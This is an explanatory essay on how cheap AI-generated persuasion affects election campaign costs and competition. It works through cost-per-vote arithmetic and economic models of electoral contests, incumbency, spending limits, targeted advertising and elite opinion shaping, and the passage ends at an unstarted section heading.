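# Cheap AI persuasion and political competition

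## What campaigns pay for when they try to win a vote

Candidates, parties and advocacy groups that back a candidate or ballot measure spend money on election campaigns to change how people vote, or whether they vote at all. Until recently, people had to write every campaign message and hold every conversation with a voter. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has removed that limit. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a letter for a particular voter, or hold a short conversation with them about immigration, for a few cents of computing. This sharply lowers one of the costs of campaigning, but how much it lowers the cost of winning a vote depends on the other costs and on which campaigns bear them.

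Political advertisers in the United States spent more than $12 billion over the two years that ended with the November 2026 midterms, according to a count by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). That is 8% more than in the 2024 cycle, and the first time spending in a midterm cycle has exceeded spending in a presidential one. Advertisers spent $600 million on a single Senate race in Texas. The count covers federal, state and local races but includes only advertising, not salaries, offices or door-to-door work. Television still gets most of the money. Broadcast and cable together took about 61% of what advertisers had spent by October 28, although streaming services had overtaken cable, according to *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026).

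### Four parts of the cost

To win a vote, a campaign has to make a message, choose who should get it, and get those people to see or hear it. Even when they do, the message usually doesn't win their votes.

Campaigns pay writers, designers, translators and film crews to make their messages. Costs can be fixed or marginal. A campaign pays a fixed cost once, however many people it contacts, such as the cost of filming an ad or subscribing to a database for a year. A marginal cost is the cost of one more message, contact or conversation. A television ad has a high fixed cost, but a campaign can show the same ad to a million viewers. Sending a different letter to each of a million voters used to require writing a million letters, so campaigns wrote only a handful of versions. Generative AI reduces both kinds of cost, and brings the marginal cost nearly to zero.

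To choose who receives a message, campaigns buy or build lists of voters, add what they can learn about each person, and estimate who might change their mind or stay at home. Microtargeting means using personal data to choose who gets which message. Tailoring means changing the content of a message to suit its recipient. People often confuse the two, but a campaign can do either alone. Mailing one leaflet only to parents of young children, for example, is microtargeting without tailoring. A chatbot on a campaign's website that asks every visitor what worries them and answers accordingly tailors its messages without using a list. LLMs help less with microtargeting than with tailoring, because the data still cost money and campaigns were ranking voters with statistical models long before chatbots. But AI may make the data more valuable, since a campaign that knows many details about a voter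 can now afford to write a message that uses them.

Exposure means that a person sees, hears or reads the message. Advertisers usually quote its price as CPM, the price of showing an advertisement one thousand times, so a CPM of $50 comes to five cents a showing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip cost between $2.70 and $8.10 per thousand showings, according to Google's figures. Campaign professionals told them to expect about $50, based on the 2024 election. Sellers charge more when more buyers want the same audience, so prices climb as election day approaches and many campaigns bid for the same people. Cheaper writing does not increase the number of those people or the hours they spend watching, and it could raise the price of exposure if it leads more campaigns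 to buy ads.

Emails and text messages cost very little to send, but reaching a reader costs more because many recipients don't read them. If a text costs three cents to send and one recipient in five reads it, each reading costs fifteen cents. A flood of machine-written texts is likely to lower the share that gets read, which would raise the cost of each reading.

Conversations are harder to arrange, because the voter has to agree to talk. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with a political chatbot. Fifty-five people typed at least one statement to it. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents went on computing and the rest on recruiting the participant. These were small university trials, and a campaign with an experienced advertising team might recruit people for less. But even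 if it cut the advertising cost per conversation to a tenth, computing would still make up less than a seventh of the total.

The remaining factor is the chance that exposure changes a vote. Campaigns don't pay for this directly, but it determines how many exposures they have to buy. A vote can change through persuasion, which changes what a person thinks or whom they would vote for, or through mobilization, which gets people who already agree to vote or act. In a close race between two candidates, a supporter who turns out narrows the gap by one vote, while a voter who switches sides narrows it by two, because the opponent also loses a vote. Generative AI might make either change more likely, for instance by finding the argument that suits a particular person or by answering objections as they come up. That gain would be separate from the benefit of cheaper writing and, as the arithmetic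 below suggests, potentially much bigger.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The distinction between exposure and effect comes from political science. In a 1992 book on how people form political opinions, John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Whether they receive it depends mostly on how closely they follow politics, and whether they accept it depends on how well it fits the values they already hold.

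The people most likely to hear a campaign's message tend to be the hardest to persuade. Someone who follows politics every day will hear about a new charge against their party's candidate within hours, and will have reasons ready to dismiss it. Someone who takes no interest in politics has no such reasons and might well believe the charge, but never hears about it. So it often costs a campaign the most to reach the people it could persuade most easily.

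A message has to be read and then persuade the reader, so the probabilities of the two steps multiply. Suppose one in ten recipients reads a leaflet and two in a hundred readers change their vote. The leaflet then wins two votes per thousand copies. Doubling either the share of recipients who read it or the share of readers it persuades would raise that to four.

Chen and colleagues complained in 2025 that almost all research on LLM persuasion had measured only acceptance. Researchers pay participants to read the message or talk to the chatbot, which removes a campaign's most expensive problem, getting people's attention. The results may still be correct, but they only show how persuasive an LLM is once it has that attention.

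### The cost per net vote

The parts fit together in one division:

cost per net vote = cost of one contact ÷ change in vote probability that the contact causes

"Net" means that only the difference the contact made counts, since some contacts backfire and many people who vote as the campaign wanted after a contact would have done so anyway. The difference is given in percentage points, so a move from 50% to 52% is two points, although it is also a 4% rise.

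Suppose a campaign mails letters to undecided voters at $2 each, and each letter raises the chance that its recipient votes for the candidate by half a percentage point (0.005). The campaign needs 200 letters to gain one vote, so each vote gained costs $400 ($2 ÷ 0.005).

Suppose ten cents of the $2 pays for writing and design, ten cents for data on whom to write to, and $1.80 for printing and postage. The table changes one thing at a time, except in its last row.

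| What changes | Cost per letter | Effect in points | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | 0.50 | $400 |
| Writing becomes free | $1.90 | 0.50 | $380 |
| Printing and postage fall by half | $1.10 | 0.50 | $220 |
| The letter works twice as well | $2.00 | 1.00 | $200 |
| Writing becomes free, but the letter works half as well | $1.90 | 0.25 | $760 |

Free writing lowers the cost per net vote by 5%, because writing was 5% of the cost. If the campaign kept its human writers and they raised the effect from 0.50 to 0.53 points, it would save about as much, with the cost per net vote falling to about $377. As the last row shows, a campaign that saves ten cents a letter on writers but sends letters that are half as persuasive nearly doubles its cost per net vote.

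The same calculation for real advertising uses smaller numbers. Chen and colleagues estimated that an ordinary video ad costs five cents per showing and assumed, very cautiously, that one showing persuades 0.05% of viewers, which gives $100 per persuaded voter.

There are two situations in which the letter is a poor guide, and both matter for who gains from AI.

One is the small campaign. The formula above uses the cost of one more contact. To get the average cost over a whole campaign, the fixed cost has to go back in:

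average cost per net vote = (fixed cost ÷ number of contacts + marginal cost of a contact) ÷ effect

Suppose a video ad costs $20,000 to produce and five cents each time it is shown. For a Senate campaign that buys ten million showings, production adds a fifth of a cent to each, bringing the cost to 5.2 cents. For a city council candidate who can afford only 20,000 showings, production adds a dollar to each, bringing the cost to $1.05. If AI makes the ad for nothing, both pay 5 cents per showing. In practice, the council candidate would never have made the ad at the old price, so the likelier result is an ad where there was none before. Such contests are a significant part of the market. Greenwood puts advertising in "downballot" races, meaning those for lesser offices, at about $3 billion in the 2026 cycle, compared with roughly $2.4 billion for the House of Representatives.

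The other is contact by conversation. A paid caller makes the message while delivering it, so the wage pays for both. If a call costs $2, with $1.70 for the caller's time and 30 cents for the list and the line, and it moves votes by half a percentage point, each net vote costs $400, as with the letter. An AI system that did the talking for 10 cents would cut the cost of a call to 40 cents and the cost of a net vote to $80. This assumes that people stay on the line with a machine and that the machine moves them as much as a person would. If the AI call had only a fifth of the effect, each net vote would again cost $400.

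### How researchers measure the effect

Spending records show what a campaign message cost, but its effect is harder to measure because no one can observe how a voter would have voted without it. Researchers therefore assign people at random to receive the message or not, then compare the two groups. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the message.

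In a survey experiment, recruited participants see a message or talk to a chatbot, and then answer questions. Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, and some discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support for it by about 13 points. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained. This fading matters because a campaign needs the effect to last until people vote.

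Studies that use different answer scales often report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread, instead of points. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 are typically about 25 points from the average, a message that shifts the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD.

A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives. A campaign might send canvassers to a random half of the addresses on its list, then check who voted. American states record who voted but not whom they voted for, so mobilization is easier to study this way than persuasion, which requires researchers to go back and ask people about their choice. Field experiments also need many people. With 10,000 voters in each group and an outcome near 50%, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points between the groups, which is more than the effect of the letter in the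 example. Measuring an effect of half a point with reasonable confidence would take roughly 150,000 voters per group.

Survey experiments are far cheaper, and they usually find far larger effects, since participants have agreed to pay attention and nobody else is talking to them at the time. The share of an effect that survives in real conditions, called the pass-through rate, is not well known. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of their video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Cost per vote is the total cost divided by the effect, so a rate of 1% instead of 14% makes each vote fourteen times as expensive, a difference far larger than any saving on writing. Moreover, the experiment measured opinions about college fees, and people can change their minds about fees without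 changing their votes.

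## Cheaper campaigning in models of electoral contests

The cost per net vote describes one campaign at a time, but an election has at least two sides. If both can afford ten times as many messages, it isn't clear that either gains anything. Economists study such rivalries with contest models, in which each competitor buys effort and the chance of winning depends on how much each has bought relative to the others. In an election, effort means ads, letters, calls or anything else that puts a candidate in front of voters. Economists have also applied these models to lobbying, patent races and wars.

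The most common formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980. If candidate 1 buys x1 units of effort and candidate 2 buys x2, then

chance that candidate 1 wins = x1 ÷ (x1 + x2)

Under this formula, a candidate who does 60% of the campaigning wins 60% of the time. No real election works like this, if only because many voters prefer a party before the campaign begins, but leaving out such factors isolates the effect of costs.

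### When costs fall for both sides

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2015), in *Leveling the Playing Field?*, set out the simplest case. Winning is worth 1 to each candidate and losing is worth 0. Each unit of effort costs candidate 1 an amount c1 and candidate 2 an amount c2, and both pay whether they win or lose. So candidate 1 chooses x1 to make this as large as possible:

x1 ÷ (x1 + x2) − c1x1

One more unit of effort raises candidate 1's chance of winning by x2 ÷ (x1 + x2)². Candidate 1 keeps buying until that gain has shrunk to the cost of the unit, and candidate 2 does the same:

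x2 ÷ (x1 + x2)² = c1 and x1 ÷ (x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing one equation by the other gives c1x1 = c2x2. The candidates spend the same amount of money, though the one with the lower cost gets more effort for it. Putting that back into Tullock's formula gives

chance that candidate 1 wins = c2 ÷ (c1 + c2)

Each candidate's spending and chance of winning depend only on the ratio of the two candidates' costs per unit of effort. Klumpp and colleagues give an example with costs of 0.10 and 0.15, in which the candidates buy 2.4 and 1.6 units, spend 0.24 each, and win 60% and 40% of the time. If both costs fall by 90%, the candidates buy 24 and 16 units, so voters get ten times as much campaigning, but spending and the chances of winning don't change.

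| Cost to candidates 1 and 2 | Effort | Spending by each | Candidate 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 25 and 25 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 4.4 and 2.2 | 0.22 | 2/3 |

Political advertising reached a record $12 billion in the 2026 cycle, as one would expect if cheaper tools don't lead campaigns to spend less, although many other things could explain it. *Technological change, campaign spending and polarization* (Balart, Casas and Troumpounis, 2022) also found that cheaper advertising led to more advertising but the same total spending, in a larger model where parties choose their policies too. The distance between the parties' policies didn't change either.

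When only one side's cost halves (last row of the table), that side's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, partly because the rival, facing a stronger opponent, buys slightly less effort than before. This advantage lasts until the rival gets the same technology.

The advantage a campaign could gain from an AI system that only it has depends on how much of the cost of a contact the system removes. In the earlier example of a $2 letter, writing the letter for free saved ten cents, which would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. The AI caller that cut the cost of a call from $2 to 40 cents would raise the chance to 83%, if it were as persuasive as a human caller.

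Gains in persuasiveness can cancel out in the same way. If a tool makes every ad on both sides twice as persuasive, each side's chance of winning stays the same. But Balart and colleagues also considered improvements that make the result more sensitive to differences in advertising between the parties. Each extra ad then has more effect, so parties have a reason to spend more. They also have a reason to move their policies apart, because voters in this model pay less attention to advertising when the parties clearly disagree.

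### What breaks the neutrality

The calculation above assumes that costs fall by the same proportion for everyone, that there are no fixed costs and that nobody starts ahead. The cases below drop these assumptions in turn. They use invented figures for illustration, and most hold budgets fixed, since a poor candidate usually can't raise more money just because it would be worth spending.

The simplest case is a fall in fixed costs. Suppose one campaign has $1 million and the other $100,000, and each must spend $80,000 on staff, design and production before it can contact anyone. That leaves $920,000 and $20,000 for contacts, so the poorer side makes 2% of them. If AI cuts the entry cost to $10,000, the campaigns have $990,000 and $90,000 left, and the poorer side makes 8%. Removing the entry cost entirely would raise this only to 9%, which is the poorer side's share of the money.

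AI can also add a fixed cost. Suppose there is no other entry cost and a contact costs $1, but a campaign can pay $50,000 for a system that halves that price. The richer campaign buys it and goes from 1 million contacts to 1.9 million. The poorer one would have to spend half its budget on the system, so it makes 100,000 contacts whether or not it buys, and its share falls from 9% to 5%. Whether AI helps poorer candidates therefore depends on whether they can use it off the shelf. Use in the 2026 campaigns suggests that many can. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that challengers used AI-generated content more than incumbents did and that campaign funding made little difference.

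Incumbents also get free visibility, because reporters cover what officeholders do. Suppose this coverage is worth a million contacts, each side has $500,000 to spend, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all contacts. At $1 a contact, the incumbent has 1.5 million contacts and the challenger has 500,000, so the incumbent wins 75% of the time. At ten cents, they have 6 million and 5 million, and the incumbent's chance drops to 55%. The coverage still provides a million contacts, but the total has grown from 2 million to 11 million. This requires the full price of a contact, including exposure, to fall by 90%, which free writing alone would not achieve.

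An audience that only one side owns has the opposite effect. Suppose a message costs ten cents to write. A campaign with a large email list and millions of followers pays another ten cents to put it in front of a voter, while its rival, which has no audience, pays 90 cents. The total costs are 20 cents and $1, so in the simple contest the owner of the audience wins 83% of the time. If AI makes writing free for both, the costs fall to ten cents and 90 cents, and the owner's chance rises to 90%, because saving ten cents halves its cost but cuts its rival's by only a tenth.

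Data can do something similar, because cheap writing makes a detailed file on each voter more valuable. If only one side has such a file, and we assume it makes that side's letters twice as persuasive, that side's chance in an even race rises from 1/2 to 2/3. That lead may grow as the campaign collects more data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a small model of a campaign dividing its contacts among 543 constituencies. Each contact yields data about its constituency, such as who answered the door or opened a message, and those data lead the campaign to make its next contacts in the same places. By this logic, a campaign that can afford more contacts early would know more about the voters who matter later.

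With diminishing returns, each extra contact does a little less than the one before, so a cost advantage helps less. For example, if influence grows with the square root of effort, a side whose costs halve goes from a 50% chance of winning to 59%, instead of the 67% it would reach if influence grew in proportion to effort. But a price cut for both sides still doesn't change the odds unless extra contacts eventually stop having any effect. Suppose that 100,000 voters each ignore anything after the tenth contact from the same campaign, and one side has $1 million while the other has $100,000. At $1 per contact, every contact has an effect and the poorer side provides 9% of them. At ten cents, the richer side can buy 10 million contacts, but only a million have any effect, and the poorer side can also afford a million, so the race is even.

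This depends on voters having a separate limit on how many messages they read from each campaign. If they read only ten political messages in total, the poorer side's million messages compete with the richer side's 10 million, and its share is back to 9%. Both kinds of limit probably apply to some extent, so cheap contact might help an unknown candidate in a quiet local race but do nothing for one in a Senate race where voters already get more messages than they read.

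Studies of past spending give some support to the idea that poorer or lesser-known candidates have more to gain from an extra contact with voters. *The Campaign Value of Incumbency* (2008) reviews research going back to the 1970s and reports that, with a few exceptions, a challenger's spending wins more votes than an incumbent's. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) found that returns diminished in races for state high courts between 1990 and 2004, but more slowly for challengers. One likely reason is that voters already know the incumbent, while the challenger's first ads at least tell them there is another candidate.

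### Incumbents, head starts and spending limits

Between 85% and 98% of US House members who seek re-election win, and incumbents spend about 35% more than challengers on average. If an advantage in campaigning explains these patterns, a technology that changes the cost of campaigning could change them too. In *Electoral Contests* (published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2008), Meirowitz (2006) looked for the kind of advantage that would explain both.

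In this model, unlike Tullock's, the candidate who does more to sway voters wins for certain. Both candidates have to randomize their effort, because a rival who could predict it would do slightly more and win. If voters have no initial preference and candidate 1's cost is half of candidate 2's, candidate 2 makes no effort half the time, and the other half of the time the two are equally likely to win. Candidate 1 therefore wins 75% of races, compared with 67% under Tullock's formula. In general, when candidate 1's cost, c1, is lower than candidate 2's cost, c2, candidate 1 wins with probability 1 − c1 ÷ (2c2).

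Meirowitz concluded that "marginal asymmetries in costs or technology" can explain the incumbency advantage, while voters' preferences cannot. A candidate whom voters already prefer can win while campaigning less, but real incumbents don't campaign less. Under the formula, a 10% cost advantage gives only a 55% chance of winning, and a 90% chance would take a fivefold advantage. Cost differences could explain why incumbents have an edge, but much of the re-election rate must come from things the simple contest leaves out, such as districts where one party always wins.

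Meirowitz also treated campaign finance reforms as changes in the cost of influencing voters. Limits that raise this cost generally help incumbents who are already ahead, because they make it more expensive for challengers to catch up. Cheap AI would instead lower it. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in a comment on the published article, derived formulas for calculating the effect. Suppose both candidates face the same costs, and cancelling the incumbent's head start would cost 80% of the value of the office. The incumbent then wins 82% of the time. If effort becomes 90% cheaper, catching up costs only 8% of the value of the office, and the incumbent's chance of winning falls to barely more than half.

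A cap on how much a candidate may spend is a different kind of limit, and Meirowitz found that it could help either candidate. Pastine and Pastine showed that this result depends on Meirowitz's assumption, in that part of the analysis, that voters have no initial preference. If voters have even a slight preference, the cap always helps the candidate they prefer, because the other candidate has to spend more to make up the gap and so reaches the cap first. A later article, *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012), found an exception. If the challenger gets more votes per dollar than the incumbent and the incumbent's head start is small, a moderate cap helps the challenger, though a strict one still helps the incumbent.

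These results matter for countries such as Britain, Canada and France, which limit how much money campaigns can spend. If a pound buys ten times as many contacts, the same cap permits ten times as much campaigning. The limit would in effect be looser without legislators having voted to change it, and in these models the candidate who starts behind would usually benefit.

Public funding can also unintentionally help the stronger candidate, because candidates who accept it must usually accept a spending limit. In the example from Klumpp and colleagues, with costs of 0.10 and 0.15, when each candidate is offered a grant of 0.5, the weaker one accepts and the stronger one refuses. The stronger candidate can then outspend a rival who can't respond, and wins 78% of the time instead of 60%. The weaker candidate still prefers the grant because it removes the need to raise money.

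Cole, Pastine and Pastine (2018) objected to the certainty in Meirowitz's model, where one extra dollar can turn a sure loser into a sure winner. In their own model, from *Incumbency Advantage in an Electoral Contest*, campaigns buy visibility without knowing what effect it will have, since a storm might ruin a rally or a jingle might become a hit. With chance included, the odds again follow a ratio like Tullock's. If the candidates are equally good at turning money into votes, the incumbent's chance of winning is b2 ÷ (b1 + b2), where b1 and b2 measure the time, effort and favors that the incumbent and the challenger, respectively, need to raise a dollar.

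The price of visibility doesn't appear in that formula. Neither does the incumbent's free coverage, because incumbents who get more of it buy less advertising and end up no more visible. So the dilution in the earlier illustration, where budgets were fixed, mostly disappears when candidates can choose how much to raise. It returns only when the free coverage is worth so much that the incumbent buys no ads. For example, if the candidates are otherwise equal and matching the coverage would cost 81% of the value of the office, the incumbent spends nothing and wins 90% of the time. If visibility then becomes 90% cheaper, each candidate wins half the time.

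Some evidence supports Cole and colleagues. In the 2000 election cycle, reaching 1% of voters with prime-time television ads cost $18 in one Idaho district and $1,875 in New York City. If the price of reaching voters had much influence on who wins, a hundredfold difference should show up in the results, yet earlier researchers had found no link between the size of the incumbency advantage and how urban a district is. This is probably the best evidence for neutrality in real elections, but rural Idaho and New York differ in many other ways, and another study linked the advantage to the number of television stations. The evidence also concerns only the price of exposure, and any saving AI brings there is likely to be much smaller than a hundredfold.

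The model has a similar result for voters who have seen too many messages. If they become harder to impress, but equally so for both candidates, neither the odds nor the spending changes.

In Cole and colleagues' model, a candidate's chance of winning depends on their cost of raising money relative to their opponent's. A challenger who finds it twice as hard as the incumbent to raise a dollar wins a third of the time, and closing that gap would make the race even. AI that helps unknown candidates find small donors could therefore do more for them than AI that writes their ads.

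Cole and colleagues also disagree with Meirowitz about whether reform can help challengers. In Meirowitz's model, even limits aimed at incumbents don't leave challengers better off, because incumbents respond by campaigning harder. Cole and colleagues found that uncertainty about voters makes it too expensive for incumbents to cancel the whole benefit this way. Challengers therefore gain from rules that raise incumbents' relative costs, such as a ban on using office staff for campaigning or on donations from people with business before the incumbent's committee. Such rules may also attract better challengers, since people with good careers elsewhere are reluctant to run when they expect to lose. Cole and colleagues did not study spending caps, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that caps tend to favor whoever is already ahead.

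### An argument for expensive campaigns

The results above concern which candidate wins. Prato and Wolton (2019), in *Campaign cost and electoral accountability*, studied how campaign costs affect voters and found that voters are sometimes better off when campaigning costs more.

In their model, each candidate decides whether to make a serious promise to the district, such as securing money for local projects. Keeping the promise takes work after the election, and voters learn of it only if the candidate pays to advertise it. A candidate who makes a promise beats one who doesn't. If both or neither make one, each candidate's chance of winning depends on the district's partisan lean.

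In a close district, higher campaign costs only do harm, because both candidates promise less. In a lopsided district, the front-runner is the first to stop making promises as costs rise, because the district's partisan lean will probably be enough to win. The trailing candidate then has a stronger reason to promise something and advertise it. The table applies the formulas from the proofs in *Campaign Cost and Electoral Accountability* to an invented district where the trailing candidate would win 10% of the time on partisanship alone. Costs are shares of the value of the office, and the cost of keeping the promise is 0.20.

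| Cost of advertising | Front-runner promises | Trailing candidate promises | At least one promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 48% | 61% | 80% |
| 0.65 | 8% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The case for expensive campaigns rests on the two middle rows, where raising the cost from 0.40 to 0.65 makes voters more likely to get a serious promise. But voters do best when advertising costs almost nothing, and at 0.75 they get no promises at all. If AI lowered the cost of campaigning in this district from 0.65 to 0.40, voters would be worse off, but they would benefit if it lowered the cost by 90%. So even in a safe district, the case holds only against a partial fall in costs, which is, admittedly, what one would expect if messages became free but candidates still had to pay for exposure.

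In *Higher campaign costs are not necessarily bad for voters*, Prato and Wolton conclude that governments should subsidize campaigns only where races are close, and could even tax campaign spending in safe districts. They tested the theory on 295 House districts, measuring the cost of campaigning by the price of television ads and the representative's effort by federal money for the district. More expensive ads were associated with less federal money where the parties were evenly matched, but with more in the most lopsided quarter of districts. They call these results only suggestive, and in one supplementary test the pattern loses statistical significance when they compare districts only within the same state.

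## Models in which politicians tailor messages and reshape opinion

In the contest models, campaigns buy identical units of effort, and the effects of cheaper effort mostly cancel out when both sides can buy it. But a campaign that can write a separate message for each voter can also tell different voters different things. A party or government that can persuade people cheaply enough might also try to change what the public wants instead of adapting to it. Economists have modeled both cases, and the results depend on whether a rival can do the same.

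### Different truths for different voters

Campaigns targeted their messages long before the internet. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Titova (2025) gives the example of John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, which distributed two million copies of a civil rights pamphlet to African American churches. Titova asks whether private messages can win an election that public ones can't, even if the candidate never lies and voters draw sensible conclusions from what they hear.

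In the model, policies lie on a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the current policy is at 0. A challenger would replace it with a policy x, which only the challenger knows. Voters initially consider every value of x equally likely. The challenger can't lie about x but can be as vague as they like, announcing any range that includes it, such as "between −0.5 and 0".

Each voter has a favorite policy, v, which economists call a bliss point, and dislikes other policies in proportion to the square of their distance from it. The current policy costs the voter v², and the challenger's costs (v − x)². Expanding the square shows that a voter prefers the challenger when

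2v × (average of x) ≥ average of x²

where both averages are over the values that the voter still thinks possible. The right-hand side can't be negative. So a voter on the left, whose v is negative, supports the challenger only if the average x is also to the left of 0, and a voter on the right only if it is to the right. When everyone has the same information there is only one average, and the challenger can't win over both sides.

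Whether that matters depends on the electorate. Under majority rule, Titova finds three classes of election. The percentages in the table are invented examples.

| Median voter | Left / content with current policy / right | Can public ads win? | Can targeted ads win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a change | 55% / 10% / 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Is content, but content voters are a minority | 40% / 20% / 40% | No | Yes |
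| Is content, and content voters are a majority | 20% / 60% / 20% | No | No |

The middle row, where the challenger needs the votes of people who want opposite things, is the only one in which targeting changes what is possible. In Titova's main example, which is an election of this kind, the left voters' favorite policy is −0.2 and the right voters' is 0.4. The challenger tells left voters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells right voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. If the answer is yes, left voters expect x to be −0.1 on average and right voters expect 0.2, which is just enough to win over each group. Both groups therefore vote for the challenger whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 of a line 2 units long, so the challenger wins 30% of the time, compared with 0% if everyone heard the same message.

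Suppose x is −0.3. Right voters have heard a true statement, but they have helped elect someone whose policy they like much less than the current one. They accepted the risk because x might have been as high as 0.8. But left voters reject the challenger whenever x is above 0.2, so right voters never get the outcomes that made the risk attractive. Across the cases in which the challenger wins, right voters' average loss is 0.28, compared with 0.16 under the current policy. Left voters' average loss is the same as under the current policy.

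More extreme voters are easier to win over in this model, because they are unhappier with the current policy and will accept a wider range of alternatives. If the right voters' favorite policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to 34%. The winning policies shift left even though the right voters have moved right, because right voters now accept policies further to the left and left voters prefer those policies.

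The 30% is the most the challenger can achieve. It would fall to zero if voters assumed the worst about anything the challenger left vague, or if each voter cared only about the result and asked what must be true for their own vote to decide it. In the second case, a right voter would realize that their vote matters only when left voters also say yes, which means x is at most 0.2. Titova assumes instead that people get some satisfaction from voting for the option they prefer, whoever wins. That seems reasonable in a large election, where a single vote almost never decides the result.

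The messages also have to contain facts that voters can check. Otherwise targeting can't win these elections, because voters have no reason to believe a candidate who would say the same thing whatever the truth was. An LLM would help more by searching a candidate's record for the true fact that each group would most like to hear than by writing a thousand versions of a promise, which voters would still have no reason to believe.

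### Publishing the ads

The challenger gains only if voters don't compare messages. If right voters in the example also saw the left voters' ad, they would learn that x is between −0.4 and 0.2, with an average of −0.1, and would vote against the challenger. Titova therefore recommends publishing every ad sent during a campaign. Voters would need to see the ads before they vote, but Facebook released 1,433 targeted ads from Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, to a committee of the British Parliament in July 2018, two years after the referendum.

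An archive of paid ads does not have to reach every voter directly, since journalists and opponents have good reasons to search it and publicize contradictions. But somebody has to do this before election day, and voters have to hear about it, so exposing contradictions still takes time and effort. AI makes it easier to produce more versions of an ad than anyone could read, although it could also help to read them. A larger problem is that the archive would miss private chatbot conversations, where a campaign could tell each voter something different without placing an ad.

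Publishing ads also wouldn't stop candidates from being vague. Suppose a majority on the left has a favorite policy of −0.3. If these voters knew the challenger's position x exactly, they would elect the challenger only when x was between −0.6 and 0, which is 30% of the time. By publicly saying only whether x is between −0.82 and 0.22, the challenger can win 52% of the time. The majority then sometimes elects a challenger it would have rejected with full information, even though everyone has seen the same ad.

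### A rival who can answer

In Titova's main model, only the challenger advertises. An incumbent who knew x could tell voters on the right if it were −0.3, or voters on the left if it were 0.1. Titova accepts that when both candidates have the same tools, voters choose as they would with complete information. The danger therefore comes from one side having better targeting or better data.

Equal access may not be enough to inform voters, though. Janssen and Teteryatnikova (2016), in *Mystifying but Not Misleading*, modeled two parties that know each other's positions and make vague public statements to voters who know neither. Even if neither party can lie outright, voters can fail to learn the positions when each party talks only about its own. Voters may suspect that a party reveals its position because its rival's is even more popular, so both parties may prefer to stay vague.

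This changes if the parties can also describe each other. Vote shares add up to 100%, so if vagueness gives one party more votes than it would get if voters were informed, the other party gets fewer and can gain by revealing both positions. Some vagueness may survive, but in almost all cases voters can still work out which party they prefer. Parties in this model can't target individual voters, so it supports Titova's point about rivals only indirectly. It does suggest that attacks on an opponent's policies can be useful to voters, even though many people dislike such attacks.

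In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo (2019) reached a more optimistic conclusion about targeting. Their voters are unsure of the candidates' positions and haven't thought about some of the issues. When candidates can target messages, the election turns out as if voters knew every issue and every position. Candidates have an incentive to raise each issue with the voters who care about it, even if a public campaign might never mention it. In the working-paper version, they give examples in which this result fails because there is too little competition or because voters are poor at working out what a vague message implies. Attacks on opponents can make up for voters' poor reasoning, but in parliamentary elections the attacks still have to be targeted.

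Targeting can mislead voters or inform them. It informs them only if a rival knows what the other side is telling people and can afford to reach the same voters with an answer.

### Keeping opinion close to an even split

In Titova's model, voters know what they want and lack only information about the challenger. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) examines what politicians would do if they could change what voters want.

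In this model, a ruling elite, such as a party or government, repeatedly chooses between two policies. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Circumstances change, so the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next time. It can pay to move public opinion, and the cost is convex, meaning each extra point costs more than the one before. Opinion stays where it is until somebody pays to move it again.

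To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite each time, and that moving opinion costs 25 times the square of the share of the public moved. Moving 10% of the public then costs 0.25 (25 × 0.1²), and moving 20% costs 1. There are two decisions, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second.

Suppose 60% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, and there is a one-half chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next time. If it leaves opinion alone now, it will have to pay 0.25 in that case to bring support down to 50%, so the expected cost is 0.125. If it instead lowers support to 56.7% now, it pays about 0.03 today and has an expected cost of about 0.055 later. The total is a third lower because two small shifts in opinion cost less than one large one. The elite therefore spends money to weaken support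 for a policy it currently favors.

Kunievsky proves that an elite without rivals only ever moves opinion closer to an even split, if it moves opinion at all. When the public is evenly divided, the elite can get a majority for either policy by persuading very few people, which helps if it later changes its mind about which policy it wants.

Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. If 90% of the public opposes what the elite wants, reducing opposition to 50% costs 4 in the illustration, more than the two decisions together are worth. If persuasion cost a tenth as much, the elite would make the same change at once, for 0.4. In Kunievsky's simulations, lower costs also lead the elite to intervene across a wider range of opinion. Better forecasting can have the opposite effect. An elite that was certain it would want the same policy next time would have no reason to weaken a 60% majority for it.

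### A rival who takes turns in power

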